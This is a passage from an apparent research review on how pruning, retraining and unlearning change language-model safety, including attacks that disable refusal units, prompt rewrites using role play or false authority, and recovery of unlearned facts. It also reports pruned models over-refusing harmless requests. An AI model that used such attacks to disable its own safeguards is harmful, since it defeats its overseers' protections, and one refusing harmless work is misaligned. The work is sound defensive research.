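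Ordinary pruning doesn't target refusal but may damage it anyway. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusal is a tiny part of what a model learns, so a general pruning rule can mistake the weights behind it for noise. Similarly, a fog detector looks useless on clear photographs. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but some measurements are consistent with it. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning sharply reduced genuine refusals in models that take both images and text.

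Pruning also weakened refusal in all four of Dhoka and colleagues' models. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Tool use and maths declined more than refusal did. The researchers counted typical refusal phrases and did not judge whether the other answers were harmful, so some of those answers may have been useless rather than dangerous.

Retraining then changed refusal in ways that a single score can hide. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous. After pruning and retraining on a mixture with no safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. The average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered only fell from 73% to 72%, because the improvement on harmless prompts nearly offset the decline on unsafe ones.

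### Teaching other parts of the model to refuse

If refusal is fragile because it depends on few units, spreading it over more of them should help. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested this in four chat models from three companies. Their method works as follows:

1. Identify the units most involved in refusal and freeze their weights.
2. Switch off the most important fifth of these units.
3. Fine-tune the rest of the model on pairs of answers, so that it learns to prefer the safe one. Include some harmless requests, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
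4. Switch off another fifth every 200 training steps, until all the identified units are off.
5. Switch all of them back on.

This method differs from dropout in that it removes the units the model relies on most. The rest of the model has to learn to refuse without them, so once the units are restored, they should act as a second source of refusal.

The researchers tested the models with 440 unsafe requests, each rewritten in ten ways, for instance in slang, as role play or with a false claim of expert approval. They also simulated an attacker who can disable units inside the model. A separate model scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful help). The internal attack had five rounds, and the table uses the highest score for each request.

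| Model | Prompt attacks that succeeded, before → after (%) | Harm score under internal attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6 → 13.2 | 0.71 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3 → 17.8 | 0.81 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1 → 33.0 | 0.74 → 0.33 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 68.8 → 27.2 | 0.79 → 0.13 |

The internal attack ran a new search on each fine-tuned model, so it wasn't limited to the original units. Resistance to the prompt attacks also improved, although the training data contained no rewritten prompts. Persuasion remained a weakness. Qwen still fulfilled 48% to 58% of requests that cited evidence or authority or misrepresented their purpose, compared with 7% to 14% for the other six styles. The tests did not include translated or encoded requests.

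The models achieved this while refusing only 1% to 4% of 100 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, about the same as before. The training data included other requests from the same collection, so the rate could be higher for requests from other sources. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points.

All of these models also received extra safety training, which could explain the improvement without any added redundancy. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko therefore trained other versions of Gemma with the same number of examples and the same training settings.

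| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Harm score under internal attack |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 |
| Extra training, nothing switched off | 0.52 |
| Random units switched off | 0.50 |
| All refusal units off from the start | 0.38 |
| All refusal units off at first, then gradually restored | 0.31 |
| Refusal units switched off gradually | 0.23 |

The full method lowers the score by 0.48. Extra safety training alone lowers it by 0.19, so about 40% of the reduction comes from the training and 60% from switching off the refusal units. Switching off random units adds almost nothing, which suggests that the choice of units matters more than training the model to work with units missing.

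This division is rough. It covers only one model, and training for twice as long raised the score from 0.23 to 0.32, so differences of about 0.1 may not mean much. The comparisons also covered only the internal attack, so they can't show whether extra safety training accounts for most of the improvement against rewritten prompts.

The fine-tuned model might also have moved refusal to a new small group of units instead of spreading it. To check this, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran the attack for fifteen rounds, which removed three times as many units. The harm scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below the 0.71 to 0.81 that five rounds had produced in the original models. A different internal attack was more successful on two of the fine-tuned models, with scores of 0.37 and 0.44. The researchers did not consider attackers who fine-tune the model, and they did not directly measure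 how widely refusal had spread. Applying the double-deletion test from yeast genetics to the old and new units would test that spread more directly.

A second study used a similar method and got a larger effect, but most of it came from ordinary training. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept the main refusal units off throughout safety training and applied dropout to the others. Under their strongest combination of internal attacks, the original Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 279 of 313 harmful requests, and the retrained model fulfilled 9. A model trained with a standard safety method fulfilled 245. A model fine-tuned on the new method's data with no units switched off fulfilled at most 38, so at least 89% of the improvement over the original model came from fine-tuning on that data.

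Xie and colleagues also checked that attack success wasn't low simply because the attack had broken the models. After the attack, their Qwen model still answered every harmless request in the test, and its maths score hardly changed. But an attack on a direction shared by many units, instead of on individual units, still succeeded on 289 of 313 requests, compared with 299 before the training. Spreading refusal over more units doesn't help against such an attack if those units all feed the same direction. On a Llama model, though, the same attack's successes fell from 133 to 17 after the training.

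### Removing unsafe behaviour

Pruning can also make a model safer if it removes weights that support harmful answers. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that were more active when a model wrote unsafe answers than when it wrote safe ones. They removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in several steps. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the model's score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Some of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

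The choice of weights still mattered. When Si and colleagues removed 3% in one uniform pass, 11.2% of answers were still unsafe and usefulness fell to 2.70. On two larger models, the careful version reduced unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.3% on one and from 15.8% to 3.8% on the other, but refusals of harmless requests rose by about 8 points on each.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects more clearly. They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Their pruned models also became more cautious, but harmful answers fell sharply even when the researchers disabled refusal. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

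The ability to write harmful answers can depend on very few weights, just as refusal can. Orgad and colleagues found this concentration mainly in models with safety training. Before such training, removing harmful answers reduced general ability more. Concentration makes harmful behaviour easy to remove, but it also makes refusal easy to remove, which is dangerous. The removal of harmful answers can also be reversed, since fine-tuning the pruned models on a few harmful examples largely restored those answers.

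### Redundant knowledge is hard to erase

Orgad and colleagues could not use the same method to separate factual knowledge from a model's other abilities. Redundancy is one possible reason. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes groups of neurons in which any single neuron is enough for the model to recall a particular fact. The paper calls these neurons degenerate, following Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, because each may also store other facts. Deleting one neuron can therefore leave the target fact in place and damage a different fact.

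Unlearning tries to make a trained model forget private, copyrighted or dangerous information, but the apparent forgetting often doesn't last. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model that had unlearned a set of news articles then received ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated instructions. Its score for knowledge of the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. Its general knowledge score also rose, from 33.2 to 40.8, so part of the apparent forgetting was probably a general loss of ability to answer questions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes similar recoveries and a test in which adversarial prompts recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

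A model can recover an unlearned fact even if it never stored a redundant copy. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning often trains some neurons to suppress a fact while the original memory stays intact, and further training can undo the suppression. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that a linear probe could still read supposedly forgotten information from a model's activations. They call this information redundant because the model holds it both before and after unlearning, but this doesn't show that several parts of the model store it.

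Reasoning provides the clearest parallel with degeneracy. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often infer a forgotten fact from related ones. For example, a model that has forgotten which city someone lives in can still infer that she lives in Paris if it retains the fact that she walks to work at the Louvre, even though it stores no second copy of the forgotten fact. The paper's method therefore removes enough supporting facts to block every such inference it finds, while trying to preserve unrelated knowledge.

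Making refusal this hard to remove may also make it harder to correct. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model's refusal mechanism should be spread out, separate from its general abilities, and correctable through small local changes. But spreading the mechanism out makes local corrections harder, such as stopping the model from refusing a harmless type of request. Developers should therefore check that a model refuses the right requests before making its refusal mechanism more redundant.

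### Testing a compressed model

These results suggest several tests for a developer who has compressed a language model:

1. Have it write full answers, including long ones and tool calls. Multiple-choice scores can survive when text generation has failed.
2. Test several levels of compression on both sides of the chosen one, since accuracy may drop suddenly just beyond it.
3. Measure refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones separately. Read a sample of the answers to distinguish refusals from nonsense.
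4. Compare the original and compressed models request by request. Run the original several times as well, to see how many answers change by chance.
5. Search for new attacks on the compressed model, because attacks designed for the original may not find its weaknesses. If the weights will be public, include attacks on its internal parts. Random damage is a poor substitute, since it may miss a small group of important units.
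6. If the aim was to remove knowledge, fine-tune a copy on harmless, unrelated data and test it again. Include questions that the model could answer by reasoning from related facts.
7. Repeat the safety tests after any retraining.

The safety tests also need enough requests. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests overall, a test with 100 of them will usually measure a refusal rate between 84% and 96%, so a five-point drop could easily go undetected. Even if a model refuses all 300 requests in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

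Most of the studies here tested models on familiar kinds of request. A developer should also test a pruned model on requests with other languages, spelling mistakes and unusual phrasing, and compare it with a smaller model trained in the normal way. If the smaller model does just as well on ordinary requests and better on the unusual ones, it is the better choice.
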